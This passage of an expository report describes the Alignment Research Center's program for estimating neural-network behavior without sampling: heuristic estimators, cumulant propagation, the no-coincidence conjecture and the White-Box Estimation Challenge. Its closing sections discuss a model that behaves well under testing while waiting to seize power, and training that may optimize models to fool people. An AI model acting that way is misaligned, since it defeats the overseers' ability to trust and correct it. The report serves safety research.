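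The list leaves out the requirement that a further valid argument never make an estimate worse, which no estimator could meet. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimator has no reason to favor either value, so it estimates A + B + C as 0. If someone then proves that A = 1, the estimate should rise to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2.

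A person who chooses which arguments to present can exploit this, much as the choice of theorems could mislead Hacking's reasoner. A debate between two opponents does not prevent it. Suppose a sum has 300 terms, of which 100 equal 2 and 200 equal −1, so the total is 0. The estimate for each term is 0 until someone calculates it. One debater wants a high estimate and always reveals a 2, while the other always reveals a −1. After 100 turns each, the estimate for the sum is +100. In the infinite series that Christiano and colleagues use, such a debate drives the estimate to infinity even though the true sum is finite.

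To correct for this, an estimator would have to account for how the arguments were selected, but the definition gives it no such information. Christiano and colleagues still regard its output as a reasonable belief when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. To them, the problem also seems confined to badly behaved quantities. They write that if it affected ordinary ones, it would call the whole project into question.

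### Estimating the output of a circuit

They propose circuits of logic gates as a test domain. The simplest algorithm for estimating how often a circuit returns 1 presumes that each gate's inputs are independent. Each circuit input is 1 with probability 1/2. For an AND gate, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities that its two inputs are 1, and the rules for other gates also follow from independence. Their example has three inputs, and the following gates fit their description of it. XOR returns 1 if its two inputs differ.

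| Gate | Estimated probability of 1 | True probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ = z₁ OR z₂ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| g₂ = z₁ XOR z₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| g₃ = z₂ OR z₃ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| g₄ = g₁ AND g₂ | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| g₅ = g₂ AND g₃ | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| output = g₄ XOR g₅ | 30/64 | 2/8 |

Only the last estimate is wrong. The output is 1 if exactly one of g₄ and g₅ is 1, which has probability 3/8 + 3/8 minus twice the probability that both are 1. If g₄ and g₅ were independent, both would be 1 with probability 9/64, and the estimate would be 30/64. But they share the input g₂ and are both 1 on two of the eight possible inputs, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so the true probability is 6/8 − 4/8 = 2/8.

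The estimate changes as arguments come in. If someone points out only that the two gates share g₂, the natural default is to treat g₁ and g₃ as independent given g₂. Both gates are then 1 with probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/32, and the estimate for the output falls to 3/16, which is a little too low. If someone adds that whenever z₁ and z₃ differ, g₁ and g₃ are both 1 exactly when z₂ is 1, the probability that both gates are 1 becomes 1/4 and the estimate becomes 2/8, which is exact.

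The same algorithm assigns probability 1/4 to AND(z, z) and 1/2 to z, although the gate always returns z. The estimate therefore depends on how the function is written. Halpern and Koller proved that, under mild conditions, a method whose answers never depend on the representation can do little more than deduce. The six properties are weaker than full independence from representation. Linearity and respect for proofs together imply that if two expressions are provably equal, some argument makes their estimates equal. An estimator may thus start with 1/4 for AND(z, z) and 1/2 for z, as long as the proof that they are equal can make the estimates equal.

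### Cumulant propagation

Christiano and colleagues' best attempt at a general estimator, cumulant propagation, applies to circuits whose gates add or multiply real numbers and whose inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The crudest version tracks only means and multiplies them at each multiplication gate. For an input z, it estimates the average of z × z as 0 × 0 = 0, though the true average is 1.

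A better version also keeps track of covariances. The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which is the error from presuming independence. For (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the two factors have means 0 and 1, so the crude estimate is 0. But both factors contain z₂, so their covariance is 1, and adding it corrects the estimate to 1, the true value.

Three variables can be dependent even when every pair is uncorrelated. If z₁ and z₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then z₁, z₂ and z₁z₂ have pairwise covariances of 0, but their product z₁²z₂² is 1 on average. The third cumulant, κ(X, Y, Z), is the part of E[XYZ] that the means and covariances don't account for, which is 1 here. Higher cumulants do the same for larger groups of variables. The generalized presumption of independence presumes that a cumulant is zero unless an argument lists it. An argument is a list of cumulants to track,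 and the estimator combines several arguments by merging their lists. Christiano and colleagues write that tracking more cumulants kept improving the estimates in practice, but they report no experiments.

This estimator has every property on the list except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9. If nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, the estimator takes it to be 0. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative. X and Z are both so strongly correlated with Y that their covariance must be at least 0.62, which rules out the default value of 0.

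Estimated probabilities can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 for a similar reason. Suppose each of three bits is 1 half the time, the first agrees with the second 95 percent of the time, and the second agrees with the third 95 percent of the time. If the program treats the first and third as independent, it estimates the probability that the second bit differs from both others as −0.2.

This example has a better default, which is to presume that the first and third bits are conditionally independent given the second. The probability is then 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. For the Gaussian quantities, the same default sets the missing covariance to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimate becomes +0.42. Maximum entropy gives the same values. When more quantities interact, however, Christiano and colleagues know of no repair that avoids exponential computation. They reject the easy fix of replacing negative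 estimates with 0 because it discards everything that went into the estimate and, in its simple form, breaks linearity.

### Spurious arguments and held-out examples

An estimator should also be unaffected by spurious arguments, but nobody has defined what makes an argument spurious. Christiano and colleagues get around this by using cases where any large revision would astonish experts. One is SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. If we treat the inputs to each of its internal operations as independent, every output bit looks like a fair coin flip, so a random input produces 256 zeros with probability about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Small adjustments are easy to argue for, but an argument that raised the probability to 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major discovery in codebreaking. If someone finds an argument that moves a proposed estimator that far, the argument is probably spurious and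 the estimator flawed. They therefore require that some formal version of the independence argument keep the estimate near 2⁻²⁵⁶, whatever further arguments anyone adds.

Christiano and colleagues published only a few test cases and planned to evaluate proposals on a large private set, so that an author could not simply hard-code the expected answers.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the danger by extending Cramér's model. We could let an argument prove any property of the primes, and then treat the primes as a random set with that property. The fact that only one prime is even would then correct the estimate for neighboring primes, as it should. But someone could reach any conclusion by choosing a sufficiently contrived property. Hempel had similar trouble with contrived reference classes. Christiano and colleagues believed that every fully precise estimator existing at the time would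 accept spurious arguments for false conclusions.

### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

The 2022 list barely covers how estimates should relate to one another as arguments accumulate. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, propose that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on through √120. Before calculating any digits, the estimator should count each as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so its estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

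Before reading the first proof, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90. If it expected 91, it should already be saying 91. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. The iterated estimation property requires that, for any smaller set Π′ contained in Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The expected values of probability theory obey a law of the same form.

Error orthogonality is a more demanding version. Suppose the estimator tended to underestimate the sum whenever its estimate of the first digit was high. It could then improve its estimate of the sum by adding some multiple of its estimate of the digit, so it had not made full use of its arguments. The property excludes this. For any quantities X and Y, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

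G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

Both properties concern the estimator's estimates of its own output, which causes two difficulties. First, a program could recognize expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and return its current estimate of Y. It would then satisfy iterated estimation no matter how it handled other expressions. Second, the properties are little help in designing an estimator, because even the simplest equation they imply contains the estimator's own code.

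Christiano and colleagues therefore tried measuring actual errors over a distribution of problems. Let X be an easily computed predictor of a quantity Y. An estimator f is X-accurate if the average of (Y − f(Y)) × X over the distribution is zero, which means that adding a constant multiple of X to f cannot reduce the average squared error. For example, let Y be 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3c₂ is right on average, but it isn't c₁-accurate, because its error, 2c₁, is correlated with c₁.

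Accuracy appeared to offer a general way of merging arguments, but the method did not work in two test problems. It uses a linear regression on the arguments' separate estimates to produce a combined estimate that is accurate with respect to each of them.

One problem is to find the average product of n Gaussian quantities with mean 0 from their covariances. For four quantities, the answer is a sum of three terms, one for each way of dividing them into pairs. For twenty, it has 654,729,075 terms. An argument can specify a part of this sum with enough structure for a program to add up quickly. Merging two such arguments by regression requires counting the terms they share, which is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula). The 2024 paper conjectures that every other accurate method is intractable too. Approximate accuracy is achievable when the two parts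 don't overlap too much, but the general case remains open.

The other problem is to estimate the permanent of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Regression on three simple predictors gives an accurate estimator, but its estimate is negative for some matrices of positive numbers, whose permanents must be positive. A natural estimator that uses the same predictors and avoids negative estimates is not accurate. This is the more damaging of the two results, since faster computation would not help. A regression only has to be right on average, so individual estimates can fall outside the possible range. Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy was unlikely to succeed as a way to formalize unpredictable errors, and left open whether a better one exists.

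### Two lists of postulates

Like ARC, the nonmonotonic logicians began with a list of conditions, but far too many systems met theirs. Given that birds fly, some of these systems conclude that red birds fly and others don't. No known estimator satisfies ARC's list. One reason is that System P, the logicians' list, contains only constraints, and its critics added defaults later, whereas ARC's list includes a default and requires it to fit the constraints from the start. The default and the constraints conflict in cumulant propagation, because presuming that a covariance is zero can make the estimate of a square negative.

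Estimators avoid the lottery paradox because they return numbers. If an estimator gives each of 20 tickets a 1/20 chance of winning, linearity requires its estimate of the total number of winners to be one, and there is no need to conclude that any particular ticket will lose. Irrelevance is as hard for ARC as it was for the logicians. The condition on irrelevant arguments expresses the intuition that learning a bird is red shouldn't change the conclusion that it flies, but ARC has not made the condition precise.

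System P also had support that ARC's properties lack. Adams's probabilities and the preferential models of Kraus and colleagues yield the same rules, which is some evidence that the rules are not arbitrary. ARC tried to formalize unpredictable errors in two ways, using the estimator's own expectations and using measured averages, and the second led to estimates that any system that respects proofs must reject. However, an estimator's answers can be right or wrong. The sixth digits of those square roots add up to 78, whereas Lehmann and Magidor had no such fact against which to check their conclusions about short Swedes.

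### The no-coincidence conjecture

The project's feasibility also depends on whether suitable arguments exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11 percent of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for example, we would expect an explanation. A real case is Chebyshev's bias, in which the primes up to a given limit that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 usually outnumber those that leave remainder 1. Below 100, the counts are 13 and 11. The heuristic explanation is that primes and their powers together should split evenly between the two remainders, and since the square of every odd prime leaves remainder 1, the primes themselves must lean toward remainder 3.

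Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns Gowers's idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs, so that no information is lost. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a verifier V, a program that runs in polynomial time on a circuit and an advice string, such that:

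- for every circuit C with property P, some advice string of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no such advice string makes V accept.

A circuit that behaved like a random shuffling of its inputs would almost certainly not have property P. With n = 10, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should. The chance that none does is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. For general n, it is about e to the power −2ⁿ. Some circuits still have the property, such as one that applies a NOT gate to every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some structure that can be described in a short string.

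V is like a proof verifier, except that it may accept some circuits that lack the property. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. It has only 2ⁿ independent chances to produce an output ending in n zeros, so it has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37 percent. V must accept every such circuit that has the property. Nothing else distinguishes these circuits, so pointing out the untouched bits has to be enough, and V will then also accept the ones that lack the property. If V could never accept a circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean that every unsatisfiable logical formula has a short proof of unsatisfiability, which most computer scientists doubt.

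ARC reached this version after others had failed. It first considered ordinary circuits that return 1 on every input. A verifier could detect these without advice by trying a few random inputs, and the property isn't surprising because many natural kinds of random circuit compute a constant function. ARC next considered circuits with 2n inputs and n outputs that never return all zeros. Sampling doesn't help with these, but random circuits still don't behave like random functions. Random reversible circuits are thought to do so if they are deep enough.

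Later discussion has clarified the conjecture more than tested it. The 99 percent can refer to all random circuits or only to those without property P. Hilton, a researcher at ARC, said the two versions are equivalent if only a tiny fraction of random circuits have P. Otherwise, he said, P would be no great coincidence and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture. Glauber De Bona proved in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, given a plausible extra assumption. Neyman reported that small circuits with P had very obvious structure in ARC's experiments. This is weak support, since structure is easy to spot in a small circuit and the conjecture is about large ones.

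The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some large circuit has the property by pure chance. Someone might still find a verifier that appears to work, which would be a step toward a formal language for heuristic arguments. A refutation might lead ARC to give up its belief that neural networks can be explained in the sense it wants. ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023. The forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* calls it partly "load-bearing" for ARC's agenda but adds that ARC had not worked on it directly for some time. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an agenda that has since developed around the matching sampling principle, which compares estimates deduced from a network's structure with estimates from running it.

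## Estimating network outputs without sampling

In 2025 ARC began judging its estimates by comparing them with those from random sampling, because its six properties from 2022 gave it no way to tell when an estimate was good enough. If a network's outputs have variance V, the average of N random runs has an expected squared error of V/N. For a network that returns 0 or 1 about equally often, V is 0.25, so 10,000 runs leave a typical error of 0.005. ARC wants an estimator that uses the network's weights and is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

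### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that such estimators exist. Alignment Research Center builds it up in two steps in *Competing with sampling*. The first version concerns a network with parameters θ and an explanation π, a string in some formal language that describes the network's structure. The explanation may be about as long as the list of parameters, and just as hard for a person to read. For every type of network there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the parameters an explanation, such that for every tolerance ε the estimator meets three conditions:

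- **Time.** It takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
- **Error.** Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
- **Method.** It is mechanistic, which means roughly that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

Averaging 1/ε² random runs takes this much time and has this much expected error, so meeting the first two conditions means matching sampling.

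This version is too easy to satisfy, because the explanation can simply contain the network's average output. ARC therefore gave the network a second input, the context c. The estimator must estimate the average output for a given c, and its squared error must be small on average over random values of c. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ such averages, far too many for the explanation to list. The context thus prevents the explanation of a single network from storing all the answers, much as ARC's private test cases were meant to prevent the estimator as a whole from doing so.

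ARC believes the principle on the grounds that a discrepancy too large to be chance must have some structure behind it. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might have a true average output of 0.49 when the presumption of independence gives 0.50. Sampling would reveal the difference after about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that several gates reuse the same inputs, in which case the explanation can describe the reuse. Another is that only the first ten bits matter and the circuit happens to return 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then identifies only which bits matter, and the estimator has to work through the combinations itself. If it has time for 512 of them, it counts each of the rest as one half. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of what 512 random runs would give. Because the improvement can be this modest, ARC conjectures only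 that the estimator can match sampling in general. It hopes for much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure, but the principle doesn't imply them.

The third condition still has no formal definition. Without it the principle would be trivial, because ordinary sampling meets the other two conditions on average. ARC's rule of thumb is that a mechanistic method avoids random and pseudorandom samples. ARC's researchers say their opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide the work, so for now the principle depends partly on their judgment, as c* depended on Carnap's.

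An explanation is also of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC's "train and explain" version adds a program that runs alongside training. The training program turns a random seed into parameters, and the added program turns the same seed into an explanation, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error must now be small on average over seeds as well. If explaining took as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

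The estimator doesn't have to check that the explanation is true. Suppose a training program tries many random settings and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining program can observe this but has no short way to prove it, so the estimator must accept the explanation without proof. Under the new principle, one good explanation is enough, which largely removes the problem of spurious arguments. The principle also drops the requirements of linearity and respect for proofs.

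ARC also made a stronger conjecture than that mechanistic estimators can match sampling. Sampling's squared error after n runs is proportional to 1/n, so the errors for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to infinity. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this total finite, which corresponds to a logarithmic speedup. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports estimators that do so for several problems, such as estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model, during a collaboration with ARC, found a counterexample to the general conjecture, though not to the original principle.

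### Surprise accounting

ARC proposed another measure, surprise accounting, in its article on formal verification and heuristic explanations. The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so ten heads in a row from a fair coin have a surprise of 10 bits. The total surprise of a behavior is the surprise of the explanation plus the surprise that remains once we accept the explanation.

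Suppose a circuit of 1,000 gates returns 1 on all of 1,000 random inputs. If we presume that each output is 1 half the time, this has a surprise of 1,000 bits. We then notice that the last gate is an OR, and that one of its inputs is the negation of the other. The second input could have come from any of about 1,000 gates, so this is a coincidence of about 10 bits. Given the coincidence, the circuit must always return 1, so no surprise remains and the total falls from 1,000 bits to about 10. An "explanation" that just lists the 1,000 outputs would itself take 1,000 bits, so it would not reduce the total.

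Training selects a network for its performance, so some surprise is expected. ARC's ideal is an explanation whose total surprise is at most the number of bits of selection that went into the network. This standard is hard to apply because it requires a prior probability for each explanation, which depends on the language used to write explanations. Comparison with sampling avoids having to choose a prior.

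### Wide random networks

ARC's most complete result under the new standard is for networks with random weights, which is how every network starts training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layered networks described at the start of this report. Each layer has n units, and the inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The paper's program takes the weights of a particular network and estimates its average output without running it on any input.

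The method is a refinement of cumulant propagation, which ARC first proposed in 2022. It works through the network in order:

1. The inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and all their other cumulants are 0.
2. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. The cumulants of these sums follow exactly from the weights and the earlier cumulants.
3. The activation function, such as ReLU, then changes each sum. The program treats the sums as nearly Gaussian and corrects for the cumulants it has tracked, up to some order K.
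4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer and returns the estimated means of the outputs.

The Gaussian approximation is reasonable because each sum has many terms with random weights, and the higher cumulants shrink as the network gets wider.

In step 3, suppose two units have sums with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1. ReLU lets a sum through half the time, so the simplest approximation to the covariance of the two outputs is 0.1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.025. The exact value is 0.0258. This approximation works well in a wide network because covariances between different units are small. But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, here 1, and the same formula gives 0.25 for the variance of its output when the exact value is 0.34. This error doesn't shrink with width, so the program calculates such terms separately. When K is odd, it also tracks one number that summarizes the next order.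 For example, if K is 1, it tracks the average variance as well as the means.

When Wu and colleagues removed both adjustments as a test, the program could no longer compete with sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that it found the adjustments, which are new since 2022, only because it had made beating sampling its goal. The six properties would not have exposed the problem, since they don't measure how large an error is.

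Tracking cumulants up to order K makes the average squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ. One run of the network takes about n² operations per layer, and sampling needs 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of ε², so it takes on the order of n²/ε² operations. The best version of the new program reaches the same error in on the order of n/ε² operations, if the target squared error is 1/n² or smaller. It saves the factor of n by storing the large tables of higher cumulants as products of smaller ones. Wu and colleagues prove this for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. They believe the result extends to ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, but have not proved it.

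The tests covered ReLU networks with up to 256 units per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using about 17 billion random inputs per network to find the true averages. At width 256, the best versions of the sampling-free method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. In some four-layer tests, they needed fewer than 1/100 as many arithmetic operations as sampling for the same error. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard improvement that spreads the sampled inputs more evenly, helped sampling by a factor of 10 at most.

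These figures count operations, and the program does much less well on running time. It was still faster than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but ARC says it is often slower than sampling for the same error. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a small share of the operations, which they wrote in slow Python code. Their counts also leave out redundant work that a better implementation could avoid. Nobody has written that implementation yet, so the practical speedup at four layers is a projection.

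Depth is a more basic weakness. Sampling's error doesn't grow with the number of hidden layers L, whereas Wu and colleagues conjecture that their program's error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, which roughly matches their tests. The compute needed for the best version also grows with L², compared with L for sampling. For K = 3, doubling the depth should therefore multiply the error by 8 and the compute by 4. Sampling could use the extra compute to halve its own error, so the program's advantage should shrink about sixteenfold. This is consistent with the tests, where the program began to do worse than sampling at eight hidden layers once K reached 4. Whether any mechanistic method can match sampling in very deep random networks is an open problem.

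It isn't always clear what counts as mechanistic, even here. For activation functions other than ReLU, the program approximates an integral by evaluating the function at 100 fixed points. Wu and colleagues concede that this arguably involves sampling, and leave the question for later.

### Rare outputs

If an event has probability p, estimating p from N samples gives an expected squared error of about p/N. Guessing zero without taking any samples gives a squared error of p², which is smaller when p is below 1/N.

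Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing the last ReLU of a four-layer network with a threshold that returns 1 only if a unit's sum exceeds 3. They gave their program about as many operations as 5,695 sampled runs would take, so sampling was useless for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. For events 100 times rarer than that, the program's relative error was still under 30 percent. It was more accurate than the alternatives until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer, or about 1 in 57 million. At still smaller probabilities, no method did much better than answering zero. The 10⁻¹⁸ catastrophe in ARC's example is therefore far too rare for these methods to estimate, even in a random network.

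The closest competing method estimated the means, variances and third cumulants of the final sums by sampling, then applied the program's own last step. It did worse, so calculating those cumulants from the weights was more accurate than measuring them. In trained language models, however, Gabriel Wu and Hilton had found in 2025 that the best method was a form of sampling. It draws inputs that make a rare output more common, then corrects for that bias.

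Since the estimates change smoothly with the weights, a program can also train a network by adjusting the weights to improve its estimated performance. This might matter for rare and dangerous events that ordinary training never samples. In a small trial, Wu and colleagues trained an 8-unit-wide network to imitate a random 16-unit-wide one. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason is that errors from random samples tend to cancel over many steps, while errors in a deduced estimate can accumulate in the same direction.

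### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and the competition company AIcrowd invited others to improve on these results. Under the rules in AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, a contestant submits a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each unit in the last layer. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, subject to a fixed minimum share. A software library counts the operations, so faster hardware doesn't help. Final rankings use networks that contestants haven't seen. Any method is allowed, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

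| Round | Units per layer | Layers | Depth divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced that the networks would go from 8 to 32 layers. The budget is 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations per network, enough for roughly 65,000 sampled runs. ARC's published program with K = 3 would need almost twice that budget for networks of this size.

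The best methods in Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. AIcrowd wrote this while it was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on new networks and before it had named any winners. Participants described successful variations in forum posts. One simple variation pairs every random input with its negative so that some of the errors cancel. But the posts cover only a small part of the field. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, calls the published methods a heavily selected sample. It cites an entrant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions had better scores than their own, nearly all without a public description.

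The organizers then made the networks wider and shallower, explicitly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. If the conjecture of Wu and colleagues is right, the error of a K = 3 method should be about 512 times smaller at the Phase 2 size than at the Phase 1 size. The change makes sense for a contest meant to improve such methods, but success in Phase 2 is therefore little evidence about deep networks. In Phase 1, at 32 layers, contestants with money at stake found it easier to improve sampling than to replace it. This doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that a good enough estimator exists.

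Phase 2's closing date was 17 October 2026, and a participant wrote on the forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November. The fullest account by a contestant is *Everything we tried* by 504aldo, who was then around tenth on the public leaderboard. 504aldo reports that analytic methods beat pure sampling about 200-fold at the new size, and that the entry used a quarter of the budget and had a squared error about 180 times lower than that of the simple covariance method ARC supplied as an example. The leaders were doing better with methods they had not made public.

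504aldo's largest single improvement after the basic method came from a new default for the fourth cumulants, which the program didn't have enough compute to track fully. 504aldo noticed that one important table of them was close to the table of covariances multiplied by a single number for each layer, and used this rule instead of presuming the cumulants were zero. This halved the squared error. 504aldo fitted the numbers to eight example networks and doesn't know why the rule holds. Another contestant found that a similar rule failed in the deeper layers of their own program, though 504aldo replied that the two had measured different quantities.

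Although the finished program runs no inputs through the network, its accuracy depends partly on a default based on a pattern that someone observed and can't explain. The program is mechanistic by the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) rule of thumb, but the default is inductive. The organizers anticipated such cases when they set aside a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea. ARC says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in methods that depend heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants.

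### Trained networks

None of these results covers the networks that ARC ultimately cares about. The program for random networks assumes that low-order cumulants matter most. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the program would then discard the ones most needed. ARC compares its position to a proof by induction in which it has proved part of the base case, the untrained network. The missing inductive step is to update the explanation each time training changes the weights.

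Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center describes the eventual plan, in which a program would detect structure as it forms during training and turn it into an explanation. The estimator would use this explanation to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and further training would then reduce that estimate. Wu and colleagues note that the underlying conjecture is strong. It implies that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of their strategies.

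ARC's work on trained networks began with the narrow case of a network with a single very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights. The value that reaches the output unit is then close to a polynomial in the inputs. The explanation consists of the polynomial's coefficients, and the estimator has to compute the polynomial's cumulants from them as an infinite sum. In 2025 ARC believed it could collect the coefficients during training. It could approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but it was still looking for an efficient method for hidden layers that were large but not enormous.

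A more general idea is to find a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, and to use that distribution as the explanation. ARC doesn't think this works as stated. A network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The important structure could then be in the scrambled result, and a description of the original weights would miss it.

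Even small networks can be hard to estimate without sampling. In 2026 ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that it trained on simple tasks. One of them has 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC has explained a few of the very smallest networks of this kind, but it has no mechanistic estimate of the 432-parameter network's accuracy that matches sampling.

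## Are explanations of computations easier to formalize than common sense?

People who tried to write down common sense never had a complete description of their subject. ARC only wants to explain computations, and in *Returning to ARC* Christiano argues that when a computation has surprised people, they have nearly always eventually understood it well enough for their analysis to agree with the experiment. For example, simulated billiard balls may favor one side of the table when people expected them to spread evenly, or a search algorithm may succeed 99 percent of the time when they expected 1 percent. Christiano regards neural networks as more complex than other computations but not different in kind. He concedes that for now nobody can deduce from the weights of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, how often it solves simple random math problems.

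The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and then published three posts about the obstacles to its plans. ARC recommends the posts to readers who want to understand the objections. Matolcsi puts the chance that the ambitious plan will work at about zero. He recalls that others at ARC usually said 10 to 20 percent, and Christiano now says about 10 percent. Matolcsi also says he never fully understood how Christiano and Mark Xu, another ARC researcher, pictured the plan, so some of his objections may have answers he missed.

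### A fully specified system

The frame problem arose because nobody can list everything that might happen to a parked car. A neural network's weights determine its output for every input, so no unlisted circumstance can change it. Anything missing from an explanation of the network's behavior is in the weights.

Matolcsi objects that a trained network also contains facts that came from outside it. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama". A full explanation would include the 2008 American election, which nobody could work out from the weights. An explanation based on the network alone has to take as given that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training text. Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities.

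Suppose that in every test, a model behaves nicely when the prompt asks it to. If we take this behavior as given, like any other regularity in the data, we learn nothing about whether the model is honest or is waiting for a chance to seize power. ARC therefore needs a way to take "Obama" as given without taking the nice behavior as given too. Matolcsi thought the project was most likely to fail on this problem, because ARC kept postponing its other hard questions until it had solved this one.

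Generating inputs instead of using real data would not avoid the problem. One network could turn random noise into inputs and a second could decide which outputs are catastrophic, so that the frequency of catastrophes would be a question about computation alone. But the generating network has to learn from real data, so it would still contain the brute facts. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi in 2025 at first thought that a framework for explaining networks would be useful even without an answer to this problem. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that no realistic application could avoid it, but still thought it would be easier to tackle once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

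In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that its answers to most of Matolcsi's questions had become clearer and "much bolder: less ambiguous, more falsifiable". In 2025 ARC had expected to treat some logical facts as brute, meaning that they have no explanation. One example was the chess player's rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. This was alarming because ARC might then have to treat "the model tells the truth" as brute too. ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation. Given a chess network and a particular opponent, an estimator should be able to deduce how much less often the network wins after losing its queen, more accurately than someone could by playing out a number of games.

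On this view, brute facts remain only where data come from an unknown source, and ARC prefers the simplest facts that suffice there. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, whereas the fact that a particular model always behaves nicely when asked is about as complicated as the model itself. The model's good behavior could be a brute fact about the data only if someone had discarded every example on which it misbehaved, and no sensible learner would start by assuming that.

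Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center gives another reason for treating data and model differently. Training has optimized the model's parameters to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them. Nobody has optimized the facts of nature this way, unless someone has tampered with the data. We can therefore count how often users ask for homework help and rely on the result, while refusing to judge the model by its track record.

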